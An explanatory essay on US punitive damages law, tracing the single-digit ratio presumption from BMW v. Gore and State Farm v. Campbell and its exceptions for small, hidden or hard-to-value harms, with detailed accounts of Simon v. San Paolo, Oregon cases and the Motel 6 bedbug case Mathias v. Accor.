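# Small, nominal and hard-to-detect harms as exceptions to single-digit punitive damages ratios

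## Punitive damages and the single-digit ratio

Punitive damages are money that a defendant in a civil lawsuit must pay on top of compensation, to punish and deter. American juries award them for conduct much worse than carelessness. Alabama, for example, requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud, wantonness or malice. Until the 1990s, states in practice controlled the size of these awards. Then the US Supreme Court began to enforce a constitutional ceiling. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), it gave a rough figure for that ceiling, saying that few awards of much more than nine times the compensation would survive.

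The Court left room for higher ratios where an outrageous act does little economic damage, where the injury is hard to detect, or where the harm is hard to value in money. The scope of these exceptions matters to anyone who suffers a small loss because of someone else's very bad conduct. It also matters to the newer question of what a court could do about an AI system that causes a minor accident but might have caused a catastrophe.

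### The kinds of damages, and who sets them

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's loss. This includes economic loss, such as a repair bill or missed wages, and noneconomic harm, which is harm without a market price, such as pain, fear or humiliation. Nominal damages are a token sum, often $1, for a plaintiff who proves that the defendant violated a right but proves no loss. For example, a landowner might receive them if a neighbour walks across the lawn after a warning to keep off but does no damage. Punitive damages depend on how the defendant behaved. Courts presume that compensation has made the plaintiff whole, and they allow punitive damages only where the conduct was bad enough to warrant more than compensation.

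A jury usually sets both compensatory and punitive damages, sometimes in two stages. The Associated Press reported in *California socialite and ex-Dodger must pay $22M in punitive damages* (2026) that a Los Angeles jury in June 2026 ordered Rebecca Grossman and the former baseball pitcher Scott Erickson to pay $176 million in compensatory damages over the deaths of two young brothers struck by Grossman's car in a hit-and-run. A week later, the jury added $21 million in punitive damages against Grossman and $1.17 million against Erickson. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was about 0.13 to 1.

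Low ratios are common. Monsanto's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026), in which the maker of the weedkiller Roundup asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, cites figures from the Court's decision in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008). The median ratio was 0.62 or 0.66 to 1, depending on whether a jury or a judge made the award. A few very large awards raise the mean to 2.9 to 1 for juries and 1.6 to 1 for judges. Disputes over constitutional limits therefore concern a minority of cases.

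A judge who finds a jury's award excessive can order a remittitur, which gives the plaintiff a choice between a smaller sum and a new trial. Judges also cut awards on constitutional grounds. JD Journal (2025) reported that a Missouri judge did so in April 2024, reducing a $1.56 billion Roundup verdict, $1.5 billion of it punitive, to $611 million. *Monsanto Seeks High Court Review Of Case Involving $549.9M Roundup Damages Award* (Mealey's, 2026) put the punitive part of the reduced award at $549.9 million. That leaves about $61 million in compensation, so the judge cut the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages from roughly 25 to 1 to 9 to 1. The choice of nine goes back to two Supreme Court cases, known as *Gore* and *Campbell*.

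### A repainted car: BMW v. Gore

In January 1990 Ira Gore, a doctor, bought a new BMW from a dealer in Birmingham, Alabama, for $40,750.88. Nine months later he took it to a detailing shop, whose owner noticed signs of a second coat of paint. BMW's American distributor had repainted the car at a cost of $601.37, apparently because acid rain had damaged the finish on the way from Germany. Since 1983 the distributor's policy had been not to tell dealers or buyers about repairs costing 3 percent or less of a car's suggested price.

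Gore sued for fraud. A former dealer testified that a repainted BMW was worth about 10 percent less than an untouched one, and the jury set compensation at $4,000. Gore also showed that BMW had sold 983 refinished cars as new across the country. He asked for $4 million in punitive damages, roughly $4,000 for each of a thousand cars, and the jury awarded the full amount. The Alabama Supreme Court halved it, ruling that the jury should not have counted sales in other states. The remaining $2 million was 500 times Gore's loss.

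In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the award by five votes to four. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law and which the Court reads as prohibiting "grossly excessive" punishment. The majority reasoned that people should have fair notice of what conduct a state will punish and how severely. It set out three guideposts for deciding whether a defendant had that notice.

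The first and most important guidepost is reprehensibility, or how blameworthy the conduct was. A court asks whether the harm was physical or only economic, whether the defendant showed indifference to anyone's health or safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the defendant repeated the conduct, and whether the harm came from malice or deceit rather than accident. By these measures, BMW's conduct was not very blameworthy. The new paint had no effect on the car's safety or performance, the company had told no deliberate lies, and its 3 percent threshold matched the strictest state disclosure law then in force.

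The second guidepost is the ratio between the punitive award and the harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff. Potential harm counts because of *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million award on about $19,000 of actual damages. The defendant had schemed to obtain oil and gas royalties, and success would have cost the plaintiffs millions, so the majority in *Gore* could describe the relevant ratio as no more than 10 to 1. In *Gore* itself, nobody suggested that BMW's paint policy threatened any buyer with a further loss. Even measured against the combined losses of all 14 Alabama buyers of repainted cars, the award was 35 times the harm.

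The third guidepost is a comparison of the punitive award with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. Alabama's maximum was $2,000 per violation, so BMW's penalties for all 14 Alabama sales would have totaled at most $28,000. A company lawyer reading the state's statutes would have had no reason to expect liability in the millions.

The U.S. Supreme Court left the new figure to the Alabama courts. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1997), the Alabama Supreme Court ordered a remittitur, giving Gore 21 days to accept $50,000, or 12.5 times his loss, or face a new trial. For guidance, the court looked to an earlier Alabama case about a repainted BMW, in which the buyer won $2,350 in compensation and $10,815 in punitive damages. It found the third guidepost of little use, since a $2,000 fine would not even have taken away BMW's profit on the one car. Justice Almon agreed to the reduction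 but thought the reviewing courts had undervalued what the original award achieved. Five days after the $4 million verdict, BMW had begun to disclose every repair nationwide.

### An insurer's gamble: State Farm v. Campbell

*Gore* gave lower courts three considerations but no number, though it established that 500 to 1 was far too high. The Supreme Court supplied a number seven years later, in a case that arose from a 1981 accident on a two-lane road in Utah. Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass six vans and drove into the path of an oncoming car. Its driver, Todd Ospital, swerved to avoid him and died in a collision with a third car. That car's driver, Robert Slusher, was permanently disabled.

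Ospital's estate and Slusher offered to settle for Campbell's policy limit of $50,000, or $25,000 each. Campbell's insurer, State Farm, rejected the offers against the advice of one of its investigators. It assured Campbell and his wife Inez that their assets were safe and that they did not need their own lawyer. The jury found Campbell entirely at fault and set the damages at $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the $135,849 above the policy limit, and its lawyer told the couple they might want to put for-sale signs on their property. It paid the whole judgment only after Campbell lost his appeal in 1989.

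The Campbells sued State Farm for bad faith, fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Their lawyers presented the case as part of a national scheme to hold down payouts, and the trial judge let the jury hear evidence of the company's practices in many states over 20 years. The jury awarded $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The judge cut these to $1 million and $25 million. The Utah Supreme Court then restored the $145 million, citing among other things State Farm's wealth and the small chance that anyone would catch such conduct.

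Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse, calling the case "neither close nor difficult". They objected mainly that the Utah courts had punished State Farm for its business as a whole. A court may punish a defendant for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, but most of the evidence had nothing to do with the Campbells' kind of claim. They also held that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award. On the third guidepost, the most comparable civil penalty was a $10,000 fine for fraud.

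Justice Kennedy's majority opinion again declined to draw a bright line, but added that in practice few awards that exceed a single-digit ratio "to a significant degree" will satisfy due process. The wording of this single-digit presumption is looser than many summaries of it, and a ratio slightly above nine may pass. In 2024, for example, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Bibas, upheld $200,000 in punitive damages on $20,000 of compensation against a prison guard who had sexually abused a prisoner.

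Kennedy also mentioned two lower ratios. The first was 4 to 1. In 1991, in Pacific Mutual v. Haslip, the Court had allowed a punitive award of more than four times the compensation while remarking that it might be close to the constitutional line. Kennedy cited this alongside some 700 years of statutes that doubled, tripled or quadrupled a victim's damages, and called these ratios instructive but not binding. The second was 1 to 1. Where compensation is already substantial, he wrote, an equal punitive award may be the most due process allows. He considered the Campbells' $1 million substantial because it compensated them for a year and a half of distress with little economic loss, and part of it was probably for their outrage at State Farm, which punitive damages also address. He thought the facts would likely justify a punitive award at or near $1 million.

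In *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*, Nehring (2004), writing for the Utah court, treated Kennedy's remark as a prediction rather than an order and did not follow it. The court set the final punitive award at $9,018,780.75, exactly nine times the compensatory and special damages. Nehring reasoned that causing someone $1 million of distress and humiliation is worse than causing $1 million of financial loss, and so deserves a ratio near the top of the permitted range.

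Courts still disagree about the 1-to-1 remark. Monsanto's brief describes an entrenched split between courts that treat equality as the limit once compensation is substantial and courts that do not. The company had an interest in stressing the division, but the Missouri award of nine times compensation shows at least that some courts will go well above 1 to 1. The U.S. Supreme Court did not settle the point in *Monsanto Company v. Daniel Anderson, et al* (2026). Its June 30 order vacated the Missouri judgment and sent it back for reconsideration in light of a ruling in another Roundup case on whether federal pesticide law overrides state claims about missing warnings.

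Three justices had dissented in 2003. Scalia and Thomas held that the Constitution does not limit the size of punitive damages. Ginsburg wrote that nobody could object if a legislature set benchmarks of nine to one or one to one, but that a federal court should not impose them on the states. She also thought the majority had left out the worst of the facts, including testimony that State Farm trained its staff to target "the weakest of the herd", customers too old, poor or ill-informed to fight back.

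### The same ratio applied to small losses

A ratio ties the size of the punishment to the size of the loss. Nine to one gives the following results.

| Loss the plaintiff proves | Punitive damages at 9 to 1 | Defendant pays in all |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (nominal damages) | $9 | $10 |
| $100 | $900 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $9 million | $10 million |

The rule allows $9 in punitive damages in one case and $9 million in another, regardless of which defendant behaved worse. Suppose a man cuts the brake line of his neighbour's car. If the neighbour spots the leaked fluid in the morning, the loss is a $100 repair. If she does not, it may be $1 million in injuries. His conduct and intent are the same either way, yet a court that applied a nine-to-one limit to the actual loss alone could award up to $900 in punitive damages in the first case and $9 million in the second.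 Counting potential harm, as the Court did with the oil and gas royalties, would help this neighbour but not the landowner with the trampled lawn, who was never in danger of losing much.

The 1-to-1 remark shrinks the gap a little, because it may bring the bottom row of the table down to $1 million, but it does not raise the top rows. Kennedy defended single-digit multiples partly by arguing that they still achieve the state's goals of deterrence and retribution. That is easy to believe when compensation is $1 million, but an award of nine dollars will not deter anyone, and few lawyers would take a case for a share of it. A defendant who expects to do only small or unprovable damage could therefore treat the liability as a minor running cost. The majority in *Campbell* saw at least part of this problem and allowed for higher ratios in the paragraph directly after the presumption.

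## What the Supreme Court said about small and hidden harms

The higher-ratio exception rests on two sentences in *Gore* and one in *Campbell*. In *Gore*, Justice Stevens repeated for the majority that no mathematical formula marks the constitutional line. He then wrote that a low compensatory award may support a higher ratio than a high one if, for example, "a particularly egregious act has resulted in only a small amount of ...". He added that a higher ratio may also be justified where "the injury is hard to detect" or where "the monetary value of noneconomic harm might have been difficult to determine".

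Under each ground, compensation can be a poor guide to punishment for a different reason. Under the first, the act was much worse than its result, as with the cut brake line that costs the neighbour only a $100 repair. Under the second, victims who do not know they have lost anything never sue, so the damages in the one case that reaches court represent a fraction of the harm. Under the third, a jury has to guess at a figure for fear, humiliation and similar injuries, and if the guess is too low, every multiple of it will be too low as well. Stevens did not spell out these reasons, and he offered the first ground only as an example, so he probably did not mean the list to be complete.

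When the Court decided *Gore* in 1996, it had not yet named a figure, so "a higher ratio" could only mean higher than the ratio for a large compensatory award. Seven years later, in *Campbell*, Justice Kennedy turned the same words into an exception to the single-digit presumption. He wrote that because there are no rigid benchmarks, ratios "greater than those we have previously upheld" may satisfy due process where a particularly egregious act has done little economic damage. He mentioned the other two grounds only in a parenthesis after a citation, describing *Gore* as "positing" that a higher ratio "might be necessary". The Court thus adopted the first ground as its own and only reported the other two.

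Kennedy did not say how far above nine a court may go. Justice Ginsburg noted in her dissent that in *TXO*, the oil and gas royalties case, the Court had upheld an award that was 526 times the actual damages, and 10 to 1 only if potential harm counted. A ratio greater than those previously upheld could therefore mean one above 10 or one above 526, though Kennedy presumably meant above 10.

His next sentence made the converse point, the 1-to-1 remark about substantial compensation. Together, the two sentences describe a sliding scale on which the permissible ratio falls as compensation rises. Neither opinion gives dollar figures for the scale, so the facts of the two cases are the best evidence of how it works.

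### Gore: a small loss without an egregious act

Ira Gore's $4,000 loss was small, but BMW's conduct was not egregious enough to meet the other half of the first ground. Stevens concluded that BMW's silence about its repainting was bad enough to justify liability, and even a modest punitive award, but not a large one. Months before Gore's trial, another Alabama jury found that BMW had defrauded a buyer named Yates through the same policy. It awarded him about as much compensation as Gore received and no punitive damages.

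Gore had a better claim to the second ground, that the injury was hard to detect. He drove his car for nine months without noticing that it had been repainted. Records in the Yates case indicated that BMW had sold more than 5,800 repaired cars as new. Yet before Yates and Gore sued, BMW and its dealers had faced only 14 lawsuits over presale paint or other damage, and only one of those concerned a car that BMW had repainted.

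Stevens mentioned the nine months only as a sign that the harm was slight, since the repainting had not affected even the car's appearance in that time. He may have thought that no hidden injury could justify a ratio of 500 to 1, or that the second ground, like the first, requires very bad conduct. The opinion is consistent with either view.

### Campbell: small economic loss, large distress

Kennedy wrote that the Campbells had suffered "only minor economic injuries" during the 18 months in which State Farm refused to pay. He accepted that the company deserved some punishment, and he noted the trial court's finding that its employees had altered records to make Curtis Campbell look less culpable. Read literally, the first ground nearly covered the case, because the conduct was bad and the economic damages were small.

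Kennedy did not consider that reading. He looked at the whole award, found that $1 million was substantial, and applied the converse rule. So the word "economic" in the first ground matters less than it appears to, because a plaintiff with trivial bills and a large award for distress does not have a small award. This fits the start of Stevens's sentence, which refers to low awards of "compensatory damages" in general. Kennedy may also not have regarded State Farm's treatment of the couple as "particularly egregious", since he thought a more modest punishment would have been enough. In that case the Campbells failed both halves of the test.

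The Campbells also show the limits of the third ground. Nearly all their harm was emotional distress, which is hard to value, and the jury and the trial judge had differed by $1.6 million over its value. If difficulty of valuation were enough by itself, almost every plaintiff claiming distress would escape the single-digit presumption. Kennedy instead called the $1 million award "complete compensation". The third ground can therefore help a plaintiff whose award was low or nominal, but it does little for one whose jury has already valued the distress generously.

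### A holding or a remark?

A court's holding is the ruling it needed to decide the case, and its other remarks are known as dicta. Lower courts must follow holdings but may in principle depart from dicta. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the awards in both *Gore* and *Campbell*. Since neither plaintiff benefited from the exception, the sentences that created it look like dicta.

The same argument weakens the single-digit presumption, however. The justices did not need a single-digit figure to reject a ratio of 145 to 1, just as they had not needed one to reject 500 to 1. Kennedy said only that he had no doubt of a presumption against an award of 145 to 1. A court that dismissed the exception as a passing remark would have trouble explaining why it treated the single-digit presumption as law. In practice, courts tend to read the two together as parts of one passage.

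More seriously, the Court has given no example of a case that falls within the exception. A judge deciding how egregious an act must be, or how small a loss, can look only to two cases that fell outside it. Justice Scalia had complained about this kind of vagueness in *Gore*, where he called the three guideposts "crisscrossing platitudes" and objected that the majority had left room for other, unnamed considerations to override them.

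### Exxon v. Baker: "regardless of culpability"

Five years after *Campbell*, the Court returned to the subject in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a case about a large and highly visible harm. In March 1989 the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Witnesses said the captain had drunk at least five double vodkas before sailing, and he had left the bridge two minutes before a difficult turn. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, and a federal appeals court halved the award. The Supreme Court limited it to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensatory damages.

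The justices based this limit on maritime law, not the Due Process Clause. Federal courts largely make maritime law themselves, so the Court could choose the rule it thought best instead of asking what the Constitution forbids. Before choosing, Justice Souter surveyed how American law treats punitive damages. He ranked conduct by blameworthiness, from recklessness through the pursuit of profit to deliberate malice. He then described two reasons for a heavier award that apply "regardless of culpability". One is that the "wrongdoing is hard to detect", which improves the defendant's chances of getting away with it. The other is that the injury and the compensation are small, which leaves the victim with little incentive to sue.

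Souter cited the sentences from *Gore* as his authority, but he changed them in several ways. Stevens had written about an *injury* that is hard to detect, while Souter wrote about *wrongdoing*, which is a broader category. A woman whose well contains an odourless poison has an injury that is hard to detect. A man whose house burns down knows he has lost it, but he may never learn that someone set the fire. Souter's wording covers his case, but Stevens's does not.

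The difference would have mattered in the Campbells' case, because they knew about their own distress but State Farm had hidden its scheme for holding down payouts. The Utah Supreme Court had relied on testimony that the company would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases because its actions were clandestine. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2003, saying it had little to do with the harm to the couple. Souter's 2008 wording would have covered the scheme. Kennedy, who wrote the 2003 opinion, joined Souter's without commenting on this point.

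Souter also dropped the requirement of a particularly egregious act. In *Gore*, that requirement was part of the first ground but does not appear in the sentence about hidden injuries and noneconomic harm, so the natural reading is that it does not apply there. Souter's phrase would remove it from every ground, which his citations do not support. One is the *Gore* sentence that includes the egregious act. Another is a comment in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which allows punitive damages on top of nominal ones when someone acts "for an outrageous purpose" but does no significant harm. Souter was also describing a view that others had taken, and neither factor was present in the case before him.

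The phrase makes more sense if it applies only to defendants whose conduct was already bad enough for punitive damages. *Campbell* treats any award as suspect if none of the five signs of reprehensibility is present. When at least one is present, Souter's two reasons can raise the award whether the defendant was malicious or only reckless. On this reading, a plaintiff always has to show some reprehensibility, but has to show an extreme degree of it only when relying on the first ground.

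Souter's sentence omits the third ground, noneconomic harm. He may have thought that the category of injuries with a low assigned value covered it, but he did not say so.

The exception also shaped the U.S. Supreme Court's rule for maritime cases. The limit of 1 to 1 applies where the defendant acted without malice or a desire for gain, and where there is neither "modest economic harm" nor low odds of detection. For a similar reason, Souter rejected the treble damages that Congress provides in antitrust law. Congress had wanted to encourage private lawsuits that might otherwise be too rare, but the spill did so much damage that prosecutors were certain to act and victims were certain to sue without that encouragement.

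The case did involve small losses per person. More than 32,000 fishermen, landowners and Native Alaskans sought punitive damages as a class, and their combined losses of $507.5 million averaged about $16,000 each. The Court compared the punitive award with the total and did not ask whether each person's loss was small. A loss therefore seems to count as small only if the victims sue separately or most of them do not sue.

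### Simon v. San Paolo: a small loss that did not qualify

State courts review most punitive awards. In *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding Company, Inc.* (2005), the California Supreme Court applied these sentences to a loss of only $5,000. Lionel Simon, who ran a paper supply company in Los Angeles, wanted to buy a small downtown office building from a subsidiary of an Italian bank. On June 12, 1996, the two sides signed a letter of intent at $1.1 million and promised to negotiate only with each other. Phone records showed that the seller's vice-president, Duane King, spoke repeatedly to a rival buyer the next day. At about 5 p.m. he broke off the talks with Simon, and he sold the building to the rival's group for $1 million. The record does not show why he had signed the letter.

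A jury found that the parties had no binding contract but that the seller had made a fraudulent promise. It set compensation at $5,000, the retainer Simon had paid a lawyer, and punitive damages at $2.5 million. The trial judge offered Simon a choice between $250,000 and a new trial on punitive damages. Simon chose the new trial, and a second jury awarded him $1.7 million, or 340 times his loss.

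Simon mainly argued that his real loss was much larger, because his expert valued the building at $1.5 million and the failed purchase had therefore cost him a $400,000 profit. The punitive award was only a little over four times that sum, and the state's Court of Appeal accepted the comparison. The California Supreme Court rejected it because Simon had no contractual right to the building and would not have obtained it even if King had made no promises. The fraud had therefore cost him only the lawyer's retainer.

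He also argued that the fraud could have cost him more, including a $50,000 deposit. In response, the court quoted an illustration from *TXO* in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and, by chance, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award thousands of dollars in punitive damages because the man had every reason to expect something worse. The court concluded that a potential harm counts if the defendant intended it or if it was reasonably likely, since only then did the defendant have notice of it. Simon could have lost his deposit only after signing a binding contract, and he never signed one.

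Potential harm thus increases the harm against which a court measures the punishment, while the higher-ratio exception allows a larger multiple of that harm. After rejecting the potential-harm argument, the California court considered the exception. It read *Campbell* as creating "a type of presumption" against ratios significantly greater than nine or 10 to one. An award with such a ratio needs a special justification to survive, for example extreme reprehensibility or compensatory damages that are unusually small, hard to detect or hard to measure.

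The list uses "or", so on a literal reading $5,000, which the court called "quite small", should have been enough. But the court also required a particularly egregious act, and italicised those words when it quoted them. It found only one of the five signs of reprehensibility, intentional deceit. King had endangered nobody, Simon did not depend on the deal, and there was no evidence that King had treated other buyers the same way. The court considered culpability relatively low for a case that warrants punitive damages. It pointed to a similar result in South Carolina, where a ratio of 127 to 1 on compensation of $6,191 had failed because the pest-control company Orkin's conduct was not egregious enough.

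The other grounds did not help Simon either. His loss was easy to measure because it was an exact sum he had paid a lawyer. The court did not discuss detection, but he sued eight days after the talks ended, so the injury does not seem to have been hidden.

The court set the maximum at $50,000, or 10 times the loss. Simon's small, purely economic loss raised the limit to the top of the normal range, but only worse conduct could have raised it further. The court contrasted his case with *Mathias v. Accor*, in which a motel guest's bedbug bites led to $186,000 in punitive damages on the same $5,000 of compensation. It described the defendant's behaviour there as outrageous but not very harmful. The comparison suggests that at this level of loss the defendant's conduct can make the difference between 10 to 1 and 37 to 1. Simon had turned down $250,000 and ended up with $50,000 after more than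 eight years of litigation.

### Small awards in Oregon

Oregon's courts have been more generous to plaintiffs with small losses. In *Hamlin v. Hampton Lumber Mills, Inc.* (2011), a sawmill refused to take back an injured worker and falsely claimed that he was a safety risk. A jury awarded him $6,000 in lost wages and $175,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 29 to 1. An intermediate court cut the punitive award to four times the compensation, but the Oregon Supreme Court reversed. The mill's conduct, a false statement that caused a purely economic loss, does not look much worse than King's.

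The Oregon Court of Appeals then had to reconsider *Lithia Motors, Inc. v. Yovan* in light of *Hamlin*. The trial judge had reduced the punitive award to $2,000. On reconsideration, the appeals court decided that the jury's original award was not grossly excessive in what it called a "small-damage case". The law firm Smith Freed concluded that the ratio no longer decides such cases in Oregon.

This approach does not extend to larger losses. In the Oregon Supreme Court's 2024 case *Trebelhorn v. Prime Wimbledon SPE*, an injured tenant had been awarded $10 million in punitive damages, about 33 times his compensation. Wilson Elser's *Oregon Supreme Court Reduces $10 Million Punitive Damages Shock Verdict*, another law firm's account, reports that the court approved a reduction to $2,660,373.54, nine times his actual damages, which implies compensation of nearly $296,000. The 33-to-1 ratio was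 unconstitutional on that sum, but the same court had refused to allow a 29-to-1 ratio to be cut to 4 to 1 on a loss of $6,000. The cutoff for a small loss lies somewhere between those two sums, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not specify it in *Gore*, *Campbell* or *Exxon*.

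## The bedbug case, Mathias v. Accor

The bedbug case that the California Supreme Court contrasted with Simon's is the best-known example of a court allowing a high ratio on a small loss. Burl Mathias and his sister Desiree sued the owner of a Motel 6 in downtown Chicago, and a jury awarded each of them $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37.2 to 1. In October 2003, six months after *Campbell*, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld both awards. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, wrote for all three judges in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc* (Posner, 2003). He explained why a small loss might call for a large award, which the Supreme Court had not done.

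### Room 504

In 1998 EcoLab, the motel's extermination service, found bedbugs in several rooms and offered to spray every room for $500, but the motel refused. The next year EcoLab found bedbugs again. The motel had it spray only one room, then tried unsuccessfully to negotiate a free sweep of the building. By the spring of 2000 guests were reporting bites and getting refunds. The motel's manager found the insects in some of the rooms and recommended closing the motel while EcoLab sprayed all of it, but her district manager refused.

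One guest complained of bites and moved to a second room, where he found more insects. He moved to a third and found them there within 18 minutes. By July, management admitted to EcoLab that it was only "chasing them from room to room". It told desk clerks to call the bedbugs ticks, apparently to alarm guests less, although ticks spread more dangerous diseases. Staff put infested rooms on a do-not-rent list but rented them anyway.

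The siblings arrived in November. They had come to Chicago for a packaging trade show, Greenburg (2003) reported in the *Chicago Tribune*. The motel gave them Room 504, which it had classified as "DO NOT RENT UNTIL TREATED" and had not treated. That night it filled 190 of its 191 rooms, for more than $100 each. Their lawyer, Peter Stamatis, told Greenburg that huge red welts appeared on their faces, necks and chests the next day.

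On appeal the company argued that it had been careless at worst. Illinois allows punitive damages only for "willful and wanton conduct", so carelessness would have ruled them out. Posner thought the argument had "no possible merit". The company was reckless because it knew of the risk and left it in place without excuse. Its silence amounted to fraud, because nobody who knew about the bedbugs would have paid those prices, and probably to battery as well. Posner compared the company to someone who moves a chair knowing that another person is about to sit down on it.

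The company mainly objected to the amount of the punitive damages. It proposed a limit of $20,000 for each plaintiff, four times the compensatory damages, relying on Kennedy's mention of the 4-to-1 ratio in *Campbell*.

### Why $20,000 was not enough

Posner answered that the Supreme Court had laid down neither a 4-to-1 rule nor a single-digit rule. He wrote that it had "merely" stated a presumption against a ratio of 145 to 1, and that a fixed rule would be unreasonable. This reading was generous to the plaintiffs, since Posner had himself quoted Kennedy's sentence about single-digit ratios. An Illinois State Bar Association article went further, reading the presumption as applying only above 145 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's sentence.

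Posner then turned to the principle that the punishment should fit the crime, which he took to mean that punitive damages should be proportional to the wrongfulness of the defendant's conduct. A ratio instead measures them against the plaintiff's loss. He said the penalty may be heavier when offenders are unlikely to be caught, which is why fines for littering are so high, or when the offence is lucrative, as drug trafficking is. He added that defendants need reasonable notice of the penalty, and that the law should punish a company for its acts, not its size. He acknowledged that these principles do not set a maximum ratio, and said that to find one, a court has to consider what punitive damages are for.

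One purpose of punitive damages is to deal with minor crimes. English courts confirmed their power to award punitive damages in the eighteenth century, when criminal law enforcement was primitive and it made sense to leave some petty offences to private lawsuits. Posner thought that punitive damages still somewhat reduce the load on the criminal courts. His example was deliberately spitting in someone's face, a minor criminal assault that a civil award can deter as well as a fine can.

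Compensatory damages alone would not be enough in the spitting case. A jury can hardly put a dollar value on an insult to someone's dignity, and any amount it chose would be too low to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The victim might hit back instead, and one of the oldest purposes of tort law is to give people an alternative to revenge. Anyone willing to pay the damages could also go on spitting.

Posner considered the bedbug case "closer to the spitting case" than to *Campbell*. The motel had behaved outrageously, but the compensable harm was slight, and it was hard to quantify because much of it was emotional.

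The motel may also have profited, because it could keep renting rooms only while guests did not know about the infestation, and refunds may have cost it less than closing for a thorough fumigation. A full night brought in around $19,000, so the company's proposed limit of $40,000 for the two plaintiffs together was little more than two full nights' revenue. Calling the bedbugs ticks may also have delayed lawsuits. For these reasons, Posner wanted the award to make up for the times the company had escaped liability. He wrote that someone who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much when he is caught. But that example supports only doubling the award, and Posner did not estimate what share of bitten guests had sued, so this reasoning cannot by itself explain a ratio of 37 to 1.

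His last reason was the cost of suing. The siblings' lawyer would normally work for a share of the winnings, which Posner put at 33 to 40 percent. Under the company's limit the siblings could have won at most $50,000 between them, and their lawyer would have earned $16,500 to $20,000 for a trial and an appeal. The jury's verdict of $382,000 raised the fee to $126,000 to $153,000. This is a good argument against a limit of $20,000 per plaintiff, but it justifies only an award large enough to attract a lawyer, which may be less than the jury gave.

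### The $1.6 billion company

Posner brought in the company's net worth of $1.6 billion only at this last step. He agreed with the Supreme Court that wealth is not a sufficient basis for punitive damages, since that would punish status and not conduct. But a rich defendant can fund an extremely aggressive defence, which makes a small claim too expensive to bring. He thought the company had made "a host of frivolous evidentiary arguments" despite the very modest stakes, and the only explanation he could see was that it was investing in a reputation that would deter other plaintiffs. On this reasoning, a court would have no reason to make a rich defendant pay more than a poor one if it did not litigate this way.

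He also pointed out that net worth is a poor measure of a company's resources, though neither side had raised the point. A firm that raises its money by selling shares has a large net worth, while an identical firm that borrows the money may have a small one.

Economists have objected to considering a defendant's wealth at all. In the Cato Institute's brief to the Supreme Court in a later case, *Philip Morris v. Williams*, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that a company of any size generally has enough reason to take care if it pays for the harm it causes. Their argument does not apply to Posner's, because he considered wealth only as something a defendant could use to keep victims out of court. The Deseret News' *Is punitive bedbug award a bloodsucking amount* (2003) remarked that the owner may have escaped for "pocket change". That may be so, but Posner would not have accepted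 it as a reason for a larger award.

### Mathias and the higher-ratio exception

Posner never quoted the higher-ratio exception, but his reasons cover all three of its grounds, since the motel did something outrageous that caused little harm, hid the problem, and inflicted distress that was hard to value. Because he reasoned from the purposes of punitive damages, he did not have to decide whether the Supreme Court's statements of the exception were binding. This approach also led him to consider a plaintiff's difficulty in finding a lawyer, which neither Stevens nor Kennedy had mentioned in stating the exception. Souter's remark about the incentive to sue came five years later, in *Exxon*.

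Posner wrote that his considerations "fade" when plaintiffs seek punitive damages for "billion-dollar oil spills and other huge economic injuries". He reasoned similarly that the $1 million in compensation in *Campbell* greatly reduced the need for another $145 million in punitive damages. People with losses on that scale will usually sue, and compensation alone will cost the defendant a great deal. Posner was discussing injuries that had already happened, however, and did not address a small injury caused by conduct that had risked a huge one.

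### An arbitrary number and other objections

Posner conceded that the figure of $186,000 was arbitrary. The plaintiffs' lawyer had not suggested a sum, and Posner suspected that the jury had started from the number of rooms, because adding the $5,000 in compensatory damages makes $191,000, or $1,000 for each of the hotel's 191 rooms. He thought any figure would have been arbitrary, since juries setting punitive damages have no equivalent of criminal sentencing guidelines. In his view, a reviewing court should "police a range, not a point".

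This does not fully answer the objection, because the number of rooms measures the size of the motel, not the harm to two guests in one of them. If the jury did reason this way, it set a penalty for the whole building and then imposed it twice, once for each sibling. *Campbell* allows a court to punish a defendant only for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff. Posner did not say what should happen if ten more guests sued and each won $186,000, for a total of more than $2.2 million. Still, the alternatives are not much more principled. Calandrillo (2012), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, calls the Supreme Court's presumptive limit of about ten times actual damages arbitrary. A multiple of $5,000 would also have rested on the jury's guess at what a night of bedbug bites is worth.

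The comparison with civil and criminal penalties, the third guidepost, is the weakest part of the opinion. Neither side had presented evidence on it, so Posner looked up the law himself. Illinois punishes reckless conduct with a fine of up to $2,500, and each sibling's award was about 74 times that. He noted that the motel had endangered other guests too, and then relied mainly on Chicago's power to revoke the licence of an unsanitary hotel. He was sure the company would rather pay the damages than lose its licence, but the same is true of almost any award smaller than the value of the hotel. He also cited no case in which Chicago had closed a hotel over bedbugs.

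A deeper objection is that Posner replaced proportion with deterrence. In *Campbell*, Kennedy had refused to let a low chance of detection justify the award against State Farm, but six months later Posner relied on a similar point. Greenburg reported that many corporate defence lawyers thought *Campbell* should invalidate all outsized awards. Catherine Sharkey, then a law professor at Columbia, told her that Posner's approach complied with *Campbell*. Sharkey called the opinion "very significant" because courts had paid too little attention to the purposes of punitive damages.

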